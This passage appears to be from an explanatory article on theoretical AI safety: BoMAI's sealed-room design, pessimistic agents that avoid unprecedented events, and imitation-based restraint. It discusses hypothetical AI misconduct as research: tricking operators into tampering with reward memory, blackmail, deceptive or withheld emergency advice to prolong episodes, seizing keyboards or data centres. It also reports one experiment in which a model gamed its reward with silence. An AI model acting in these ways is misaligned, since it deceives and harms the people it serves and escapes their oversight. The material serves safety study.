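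BoMAI has a prior over the mentor's possible policies as well as over world-models. Before each episode, it works out how much it expects to learn if the mentor takes over. This expected information gain, IG, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its beliefs after such an episode and its beliefs now. The chance of a mentor episode is

p = min{ 1, η · IG },

where η is a positive constant. Suppose only two world-models remain, BoMAI already knows how the mentor behaves, and one mentor episode would settle which model is true. With η = 0.5 and natural logarithms, the chances are as follows.

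| Weight of the leading world-model | Expected information gain | Chance of a mentor episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.325 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 2.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.4% |

The last part of the algorithm is a prior that penalises memory. Each world-model is a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer, which reads BoMAI's actions and writes observations and rewards. The machine has two tapes for working memory, a short one with ℓ cells and an unlimited one. During an episode it can move only along the short tape. Between episodes it can use the unlimited tape, but it cannot write output. The prior weight of a world-model is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a smaller β penalises memory more heavily.

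A world-model can thus treat the outside world as unchanging during an episode and update it afterwards without losing prior weight. If outside events caused by the agent's actions affect rewards in the same episode, the machine must compute those events on the short tape. The 2021 version also counts the machine's internal states, because doubling their number has the same effect as adding a cell. It includes a proof that the resulting prior has finite entropy, which the theorems require.

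### What BoMAI learns to do

Four of the five theorems concern BoMAI's competence. All of them assume that the true environment μ and the mentor's true policy π^h have positive prior weight.

Theorem 1 (Limited Exploration) bounds the chances p₀, p₁, p₂, … of a mentor episode:

E[ p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + … ] ≤ η · Ent(w) / ( w(π^h) · w(μ) ) < ∞,

where Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, a measure of how uncertain BoMAI is at the start. By BoMAI's own estimate, the information it gains from an episode is at least the chance of a mentor episode multiplied by IG, which is at least p²/η. The total can't exceed the uncertainty it started with. The two prior weights in the denominator convert this from an average over everything BoMAI considers possible into a statement about the true world.

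For example, if the prior gives equal weight to 1,000 pairs of a world-model and a mentor policy, the entropy is 6.9 and the bound with η = 0.5 is about 3,450. The expected number of episodes in which the mentor has at least an even chance of taking over is then at most about 13,800.

Theorem 1 shows that mentor episodes become ever rarer, but does not prove that they stop. If p, the probability of a mentor episode, falls as 1/i^0.6 at episode i, its squares have a finite sum, which is consistent with the theorem. Yet the expected number of mentor episodes still grows without limit, reaching about 38 in the first thousand episodes and 626 in the first million. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as essentially a decline faster than 1/√i, but the theorem also allows isolated exceptions. For example, p could be 1/k at episode 2ᵏ and zero at all other episodes, which would still make it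 5% at about the millionth episode. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once people are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, though this gives up the guarantee of further improvement.

By Theorem 2 (On-Human-Policy Optimal Prediction), BoMAI's chosen world-model eventually predicts the results of the mentor's actions correctly. When the mentor acts, each complete course of events in an episode has a true probability and a probability under the model. With probability 1, the largest difference between the two, across all courses of events, goes to zero as the number of episodes grows.

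The proof shows that a persistent error would keep mentor episodes too frequent for Theorem 1. If the two probabilities differ by at least ε for some h, then seeing h would shift BoMAI's beliefs, so it expects to learn something. Its chance of calling the mentor is therefore at least

min{ 1, ½ · η · z³ · ε · (1 − √(1−ε))² },

where z is the lowest posterior weight that the truth ever has. This z is positive with probability 1. The bound can be extremely small, however. With η = 0.5, z = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, it is about 1 in 15 million. BoMAI also cannot use it to estimate its own error, because it does not know z.

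Theorem 3 (On-Star-Policy Optimal Prediction) gives the same result for the policy BoMAI follows when it acts for itself. It follows from Hutter's 2009 theorem that the most probable model's predictions converge to the truth if the truth has positive prior weight. Neither theorem covers actions that nobody takes.

Theorem 4 (Human-Level Intelligence) combines the two. It shows that any shortfall in BoMAI's expected reward per episode, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero in the long run. Suppose the mentor's expected reward for an episode is 60, and the chosen world-model's estimates for the mentor's policy and BoMAI's own are both within 1 of the true values. The estimate for the mentor's policy is then at least 59. BoMAI picks the policy with the highest estimate, so the estimate for its own policy is also at least 59, and its true expected reward is at least 58. The maximum shortfall,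 2 in this example, goes to zero as the estimation errors do.

"Human-level" here means as good as one mentor at earning the operator's reward. If the mentor never takes the road in the earlier example, BoMAI is not guaranteed to learn where it leads. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor because, unlike people, it learns all it can from its observations, but they present this as speculation.

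### An incentive absent in fact but present in the model

The room ensures that outside influence is in fact useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI plans with its world-model, so the model must also reflect this. Cohen and colleagues show why even an accurate model might not.

In their example, a computer stores BoMAI's rewards in its memory. In one world-model, the reward is the number the operator types, while in another it is the stored number, which someone could change later. Under the second model, BoMAI might try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that eventually alters the stored number. Suppose the trick has a 90% chance of raising the episode's total to 100, but attempting it reduces the reward actually typed from 80 to 70.

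| Plan | Value if reward is what the operator types | Value if reward is what memory holds |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 80 | 80 |
| Trick the operator | 70 | 97 |

As long as nobody tampers with the memory, the two models predict identical observations and rewards, so evidence never changes their relative weight. BoMAI satisfies Theorem 3 with either model, and which one it uses depends on the prior.

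Suppose the memory model needs 20 more cells during an episode and the two models otherwise have equal prior weight. With β = 0.5, the operator model outweighs the memory model by about a million to one. But if the memory model had a shorter program that gave it an advantage of a billion to one, BoMAI would plan with the memory model. With β = 0.1, the penalty for 20 cells grows to a factor of 10²⁰, and the operator model again has more weight.

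### Benign world-models and Theorem 5

Cohen and colleagues define what a black-box program is a model of so that they can state which world-models are harmless. A real-world feature F assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the world, and it must have a value at some point between any two consecutive actions. A world-model models F if, at every step of every sequence of actions, its rewards have the same distribution as F would have in reality. Maximising reward within the model is then the same as maximising F in the real world.

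A world-model is benign if it models some feature whose value in episode i does not causally depend on any outside event that depends on BoMAI's actions in episode i. The number the operator types is such a feature. It may depend on the weather or on the outside effects of BoMAI's advice last month, because neither depends on BoMAI's actions in the current episode. A benign model can still be wrong. For example, a model that predicted full reward for printing a certain word would be mistaken but benign, because the word appears inside the room.

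A world-model is ε-accurate on-policy after episode i if the probability it assigns to every future event, under the policy BoMAI actually follows, differs from the true probability by at most ε. The largest such difference is the total variation distance. This definition is strict because it covers the whole future, so a model that makes the same tiny error in every episode does not meet it. The conference version, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), also titled *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, uses Kullback–Leibler divergence instead. Total variation fits the proof better because the proof relies on a 2009 theorem about total variation.

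The Space Requirements Assumption is that, if ε is small enough, then with probability 1, at every episode i, every world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy after i and is not benign uses more memory during an episode than μ does. The intuition is that an accurate model has to represent the room, and also representing relevant outside events takes extra memory.

A lemma shows that the prior can exclude models that use more memory than the true model. The proof combines these heavier models into one average model. The probability that this average fits the evidence at least c times better than the true model infinitely often is at most 1/c. The heavier models can keep becoming the most probable only if their fit makes up for their smaller prior weight. The probability of this is therefore at most the ratio of their total prior weight to the true model's, which goes to zero as β does.

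If the program for the true environment has a prior weight of v before the memory penalty, the ratio is β/((1−β)v). With v = 0.001, the bound on the probability of failure is 10% at β = 0.0001 and 0.1% at β = 0.000001. At β = 0.1, the ratio is above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

Theorem 5 (Eventual Benignity) states that, as β goes to 0, the probability approaches 1 that BoMAI uses only benign world-models after some finite episode. The proof combines three facts:

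1. With probability 1, BoMAI's chosen model is eventually ε-accurate on-policy.
2. By the Space Requirements Assumption, every model that is this accurate and not benign uses more memory than the truth.
3. With a probability that approaches 1 as β shrinks, BoMAI's chosen model eventually uses no more memory than the truth.

When all three hold, a chosen model that was not benign would have to use both more memory than the true model and no more, which is impossible. So every model chosen after the last of the three takes effect is benign.

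### How much the guarantee covers

Theorem 5 involves two separate limits. For a fixed β, BoMAI gains experience over more and more episodes of the same length, and with some probability below 1 it eventually becomes unambitious for good. Only a smaller β brings that probability closer to 1. If that probability were 99%, there would be a 1% chance that BoMAI kept returning to dangerous world-models however long it ran.

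Nobody can tell in advance how small β has to be, because the bound depends on v, which depends on the unknown true program. If describing the world took 1,000 bits, v would be around 10⁻³⁰¹, and β would have to be around 10⁻³⁰³ to bring the bound down to 1%. A smaller β also slows learning. If the true model needs 1,000 cells, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 divides its prior weight by roughly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ and raises the bound in Theorem 1 by about the same factor. Cohen argued, about an earlier version with a different prior, that if a safe value of β turned out to be too severe, BoMAI would be useless rather than dangerous.

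BoMAI is impossible to run because its model class must contain the truth, which means simulating the entire world alongside countless alternatives. Planning is also infeasible. A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* pointed out that the search grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With two possible actions and 100 steps, BoMAI would have to compare about 10³⁰ sequences. Cohen replied that a practical version would use a search that needs less computation, and agreed that someone would then have to check whether the safety argument still held under the approximation. The papers compare BoMAI to minimax, the idealised exhaustive game search that came before the practical game-playing program AlphaZero.

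Little evidence supports the Space Requirements Assumption. In Appendix D of the first paper, Cohen and colleagues test a looser claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. For each of ten standard test environments from the OpenAI Gym leaderboard, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that scored above the median. They measured environment size by the number of state variables, and memory by the number of units in the network's widest hidden layer.

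| Variables in the state | Units in the widest layer |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 |
| 8 | 64 and 128 |
| 11 | 64 and 110 |
| 24 | 400 and 1,600 |

The trend is clear, but it only weakly supports the assumption. Programmers chose these widths, and nobody established that a smaller network would have failed. The widths for two environments of the same size differ by a factor of four. The assumption also covers every accurate model that is not benign, so one exception could make it false even if the trend holds on average. Cohen and colleagues do not claim to settle the matter. They propose comparing pairs of environments in which one contains the other, which is closer to what the proof needs.

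There can be exceptions. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 cells and modelling the outside world takes 20 more. A model that included the outside world but saved 30 cells by describing the room crudely would need only 990. The strict definition of accuracy excludes most such models, because a crude description would keep producing errors. But it does not exclude a model that crudely describes how the operator would react to things BoMAI never says, because those errors never show up.

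### Before the limit

The theorems don't bound how long BoMAI takes to become unambitious or limit what it does until then. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that this early period is safe too, because mentor episodes can quickly teach BoMAI that it earns nothing more once the door opens. They expect it to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. The argument is plausible for plans that aim at further rewards, but weaker for the memory model, in which opening the door also ends the episode but the rewards already given can change afterwards.

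Letting the mentor control a fixed number of episodes at the start would not fully close the gap. In the discussion of his post, Cohen noted that BoMAI's predictions about its own policy become accurate only once it follows that policy, so a longer mentored period also delays that accuracy. He added that BoMAI would then be dangerous only if it were confused about its world.

In the same discussion, which concerned the earlier version of BoMAI, a commenter raised a deeper objection to proving safety in the limit. Each time BoMAI acts on a false belief that tampering will be rewarded, it sees the prediction fail and gives less weight to the model that made it. It would therefore make only finitely many such attempts even without special measures against these beliefs, and a purely asymptotic theorem would still hold. Cohen answered that he had wanted a proof that did not rely on dangerous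 behaviour during learning. The commenter replied that this aim was stronger than what the theorem established. Cohen maintained that the proof worked by making BoMAI's predictions about untried actions harmless, not by trial and error with unsafe policies. The commenter's criticism also applies to the final version, because Theorem 5 allows any finite number of dangerous episodes. Work on pessimistic agents seeks a guarantee that also covers this early period.

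In a prize-winning comment, Wei Dai suggested that the most probable world-model might be a short program that simulates a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings could work out that someone is using their output as a prediction, then predict accurately until a lie would serve their own ends. Each lie would reduce their model's weight, but a single lie might be enough. Dai was discussing the earlier prior, which penalised computing time. The later prior penalises memory within an episode but not computation between episodes, so it does not obviously rule out such models.

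### Convincing answers and threats

A benign world-model removes BoMAI's incentive to gain outside power, but it does not make BoMAI honest or keep its effect on the world small. BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator, so its answers are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a fault that people can safely correct by experiment, since a deceptive answer in one episode is not part of a plan to take over. If a proposal turns out to be wrong, a better-informed team can return and ask for a new one, then use the next episode to ask for the best argument against the new proposal.

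Two agents could also argue opposite sides in the same room, with both losing if the door opens early. Cohen and colleagues argue that without the room, either agent would have a reason to gain power outside and settle the debate in its own favour.

They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gives it high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat, because it does not care what happens there. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and doing nothing.

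The operator might also leave with dangerous ideas that BoMAI planted only to win approval. Dai suggested that an extremely persuasive but false worldview could spread and do lasting damage. Cohen thought this unlikely because BoMAI does not choose its words for their effects outside, and surprising outcomes rarely happen unless something optimises for them. This is a reason to expect fewer disasters, but it is a judgment about probabilities that the theorem does not prove.

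### Does BoMAI solve the long-horizon problem?

BoMAI avoids the long-horizon problem more than it solves it. Its episodes can be long, provided that the period in which its reward counts ends before its outside influence begins. The usual incentives remain inside that period, so with episodes of 200 steps, BoMAI would take the ten-step detour from the first example if the detour lay inside the room.

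BoMAI also has a reason to keep its episode from ending early. One commenter imagined asking it whether a set of symptoms needs emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, BoMAI earns more reward by answering no, because a yes would send the operator out the door and reduce its remaining rewards to zero. Opening the door plays the same role here as shutdown does in the theorems on power-seeking.

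A short-sighted agent like BoMAI could in principle carry out a long-term plan by cooperating with itself across episodes. Another commenter asked whether the agent in episode 117 might trade rewards with the agents in episodes 116 and 118. Cohen replied that BoMAI considers only what its actions cause within the current episode. It would not give up 5 units of reward now even if that raised the next episode's total by 50.

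Because of this indifference, people have to do the long-term planning. An operator can take a research proposal outside, test it for a year and come back with the results, but BoMAI will not have chosen the proposal for what it would teach the operator. Paul Christiano, another of the prize-winning commenters, objected that someone who relied on answers that merely look good would quickly fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. The theorems do not address this competition between users of different AI advisers.

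Rewarding BoMAI for real-world results would restore its incentive to seek outside power. To favour drugs that cure patients over drugs that impress the operator, the designer would have to wait for the results of a clinical trial before giving the reward. BoMAI could then increase its reward by influencing the trial or whoever records its outcome.

Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around this in their 2021 paper, though they prove no theorem about it. At the end of each episode, the operator states how likely some future event is, and BoMAI's objective is the expected logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the actual outcome. If the event occurs, a forecast of 90% scores −0.11 and a forecast of 50% scores −0.69, so BoMAI gains by informing the operator well. It learns about outcomes from a log of past events, which it models as unaffected by its own actions, so it has no incentive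 to rig the log. This version still needs the sealed room, because an agent with power outside could improve its score by replacing the operator with a better forecaster.

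## Agents that avoid unprecedented events

BoMAI's guarantee starts only after some finite episode, and it depends on a sealed room. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an agent that needs neither a room nor episodes. It acts continuously with a fixed discount rate below 1, and its safety theorem covers its whole lifetime. According to the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause an event that has never happened before.

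### Planning for the worst plausible case

At each step the agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1. It then chooses the policy π with the best worst case over this set M:

max over π of ( min over ν in M of V^π_ν ).

Here V is the expected discounted reward multiplied by 1−γ, so it lies between 0 and 1. Raising β can add models to the set, which can lower a policy's worst-case value but never raise it.

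Cohen and Hutter motivate the design with the earlier problem of an agent whose reward may depend either on which keys someone presses or on how satisfied the operators are. Suppose the agent has never tried to seize the keyboard, and the values are as follows.

| Action | If reward follows satisfaction | If reward follows the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Seize the keyboard | 0 | 1 |

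Suppose the keys model has weight 0.9 and the satisfaction model has weight 0.1. An agent that averages over its models, as AIXI does, expects 0.9 from seizing the keyboard, so it seizes it. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent's set contains only the keys model, and it seizes the keyboard too. With β = 0.95, the set contains both models, the worst case of seizing the keyboard is 0, and the agent does the task. The pessimistic agent's choice changes at β = 0.9. As with BoMAI's two models of reward, the agent never learns from ordinary work which model is right.

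An agent like this won't explore, so it can defer to a mentor at any step. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy at random from its beliefs and calculates the value X of that policy in that world. It defers if X exceeds its own best worst-case value Y by more than a random positive amount Z, which could be uniform between 0 and 2. It also defers whenever Y is 0. In the example, suppose it gives 1% weight to a mentor-model in which the mentor would seize the keyboard. It defers if it draws that mentor-model (1%), draws the keys world-model (90%), and Z is below 0.4 (20%), so the chance of deferring this way is 0.18%. If the mentor then does the task instead, the agent drops that mentor-model.

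Too much pessimism stops the agent from acting. If the set includes a model in which every action leads to zero reward from now on, Y is 0 and the mentor has to act. A single positive reward refutes that model, but there may be others in which the zero rewards start later. Cohen and Hutter therefore require actual rewards to stay above some positive minimum, which ensures that Y is 0 only finitely often.

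### The theorem on precedent

An event E is a set of histories, each ending with an action. E happens at step t if the history through the agent's action at t belongs to E, and it is unprecedented if it has not happened before. An example is "given this history, the next action will probably send an email to the White House".

The theorem assumes that the agent's world-models include the truth μ and every other model computable within certain limits of time and memory. Checking whether E has happened must also fit within slightly stricter limits. Then the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

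1 − (1−β) / (c_E · w(μ)),

where w(μ) is the prior weight of the truth and c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. The mentor may still cause E.

The proof uses a model μ_E that agrees with the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

1. The model μ_E is computable within the limits, so it has some prior weight. The constant c_E is the ratio of that weight to w(μ).
2. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so evidence never changes this ratio.
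3. The weight of the truth is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops to a hundredth of its prior value, for instance, is at most 1%.
4. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore probably stays in the agent's set for as long as E has not happened. Any action that causes E then has a worst case of 0. The agent chooses an action with a positive worst case if there is one, and otherwise defers.

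Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, but β may have to be extremely high. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999, and at β = 0.99 the bound guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the true environment μ gains weight. If w(μ) rises to 0.5, β = 0.999995 is enough. The mentor's actions do not raise c_E, which is smaller for events that take longer to describe.

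### Catching up with the mentor

Two further results, about performance, also assume that the agent's models of the mentor include the mentor's true policy. With probability 1, any amount by which the agent's value falls below the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the chance that the agent defers to the mentor.

Suppose instead that the mentor's policy remained better by a fixed margin at infinitely many steps. The chance of deferring at those steps could not go to zero, so the agent would keep seeing long stretches of the mentor's behaviour, and every model in its set would come to predict the results accurately. The mentor's policy would then have a better worst case than the agent's own. This is impossible, because the agent would already have chosen a policy with a worst case at least as good as the mentor's. Once the agent's value has caught up with the mentor's, X rarely exceeds Y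 by any noticeable amount, and the agent eventually stops deferring.

The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so it averages 0.75. At every β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

These results compare the two policies from wherever the agent has ended up. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) criticises such comparisons using a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that has entered Hell counts as a success because it could do no better from there. Only the theorem on precedent guards the pessimistic agent against the mistake of entering Hell.

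### Why not ask for optimality?

Strong asymptotic optimality, a more ambitious standard, requires that in every computable environment, the gap between the agent's value and the best value attainable from its current position goes to zero with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this standard is dangerous if the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum of 1. In such an environment, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually has no recurring opportunity to bring it about.

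The proof shows that such an agent must try every computable plan infinitely often if the occasion for it keeps recurring. Suppose the agent tried one of these plans only five times. Some computable environment matches the true one so far but gives maximal reward forever after the sixth try. The agent would never find this out, so it would not be optimal in that environment. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 1,000 tries is about 1 in 23,000.

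The agent can avoid destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A person or an autopilot that could not cause its own destruction would be severely incapacitated. An agent that is well defended against others does not qualify as incapacitated, because it could still destroy itself. The theorem covers every event, so an asymptotically optimal agent also eventually takes over a data centre or loses the means to do so. A weaker standard, which requires optimality only on average over time, has nearly the same consequence. AIXI is an exception because it may stop exploring.

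Cohen and colleagues tested an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It maximises average value instead of worst-case value and defers when it expects to learn enough, much as BoMAI does. On a ten-by-ten grid, each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee received more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and deferred on about 7% of steps. Only its exploration is safe, so it can still walk into a trap if it wrongly expects a reward there, an error that pessimism addresses.

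### Excluding control without defining power

The theorem on precedent is relevant to power-seeking because it doesn't require choosing between POWER, empowerment and the other definitions. For example, if neither the agent nor the mentor has ever taken an action that probably gives the agent control of the power grid, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not take one either. The same holds for any other account of control that a program can check within the limits.

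Cohen and Hutter conclude as a corollary that, with the same high probability, causing an unprecedented event is not instrumentally useful to the agent by its own worst-case measure, because one of its plausible models predicts no reward afterwards.

The bound also does not contain γ, so an agent with a horizon of ten steps needs the same β as one with a horizon of a million. A longer horizon cannot make the forbidden action more attractive, because zero reward forever is worth 0 at every discount rate.

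### When precedent does not protect

The theorem covers only the action that immediately causes E, so the agent may still make E unavoidable. Suppose a road earns 1 per step for ten steps, after which every available action causes E. In the model μ_E, the road is worth 1 − γ¹⁰, which is 0.65 at γ = 0.9 and 0.10 at γ = 0.99. If a safe routine is worth 0.6, only the short-sighted agent (γ = 0.9) takes the road. At the end of the road, the agent defers to the mentor, who cannot avoid E. The theorem still holds because the mentor takes the action that causes E. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) points out that "takes an action that eventually causes E" is also an event, but checking for it may take more computation than the theorem allows.

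Gradual change raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent takes over a data centre one percentage point at a time. The event "takes another point" has a precedent after the first time, so it no longer gives any protection. The event "controls more than half" is still unprecedented until the fifty-first point, so the theorem's guarantee can apply at that step. Protection therefore depends on a threshold simple enough to have a reasonable c_E. If the mentor approves each crossing, each one becomes a precedent.

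People already buy servers, lobby officials and switch off safety systems for maintenance, so much power-seeking has precedents. Once the mentor has disabled an off-switch and positive rewards have continued, the agent can rule out the model that predicts zero reward after that action. A model that predicts disaster only when nobody has ordered maintenance still fits the evidence, but it has less weight because its description is longer. The theorem offers more protection against something like a first global takeover than against an ordinary accumulation of money and influence.

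The agent also cannot distinguish harmful unprecedented events, such as the first engineered plague, from other unprecedented events, such as the first cure for a disease. For a given β, the guarantee covers only a limited number of events. At β = 0.9999999, the 99% guarantee requires μ_E to have a prior weight of at least 0.00001, and prior weights add up to 1, so at most 100,000 such models can qualify. One broad event, such as "everyone is probably about to be dead", could cover many disasters if a short enough program can recognise it.

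Cohen acknowledges in the post that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than a human. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah compares pessimism with impact measures and doubts that any method that ignores human values can both rule out every catastrophe and remain useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. The keyboard example is more encouraging because the agent needs only enough pessimism to keep one harmless explanation of reward in the set. Cohen expects this to require a much lower β than the theorem does, but has not proved it.

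### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models often restrain an agent by penalising its divergence from a base model trained to predict human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that unprecedented events undermine this restraint when the base model is an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator has no data on what people do after such an event, so it assigns some probability to their switching to a simple new policy. An agent can therefore follow a nearly reward-maximising policy after the event with little divergence from the base model, even if no human would ever behave that way. The divergence is smallest when the event is simple, and there are always simple events that have not happened yet, because the complexity of the simplest one grows over time more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

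In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply scored 0.5, and the trained teacher learned to say nothing. It used most of its divergence budget at the start to switch to silence, and very little afterwards.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns it. The probability left over is the probability that it asks for help. If one model assigns an action a probability of 0.3 and another assigns it 0, the imitator assigns it 0. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator efficiently.

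### Agents that someone could build

Cohen and Hutter's agent is also intractable except with very simple classes of models, and an approximation may lose the safety result. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) derives margins within which an approximate agent makes the same decisions about deferring as the exact agent, but gives a counterexample showing that matching those decisions does not guarantee avoiding unprecedented events. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) keeps the Bayesian framework but changes when the agent defers. Its agent normally maximises expected reward, but defers to a mentor whenever its estimated value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become less frequent.

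Without using Bayesian inference, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first prove that an agent that asks a mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even when the mentor never would. In their construction, situations fall into many separate sections, each with its own safe action, and a wrong action carries a small risk of catastrophe. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, an agent that guesses in the remaining sections has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving. This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's result, because their bound guarantees nothing when the truth has too little prior weight.

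Plaut, Zhu and Russell get a positive result by assuming that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the usual sense. Before taking an action, their agent asks for help if the mentor has never shown it that action in a similar enough situation. The agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's then goes to zero as the number of steps grows, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues later extend this to earning reward in MDPs with irreversible moves, comparing agent and mentor from the same starting state.

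This rule handles gradual change better than a list of precedents does, because the agent's own unsupervised steps never count as examples. If each step moves the situation by 0.01 in the same direction and the limit is 0.05, the agent has to ask again by the sixth step.
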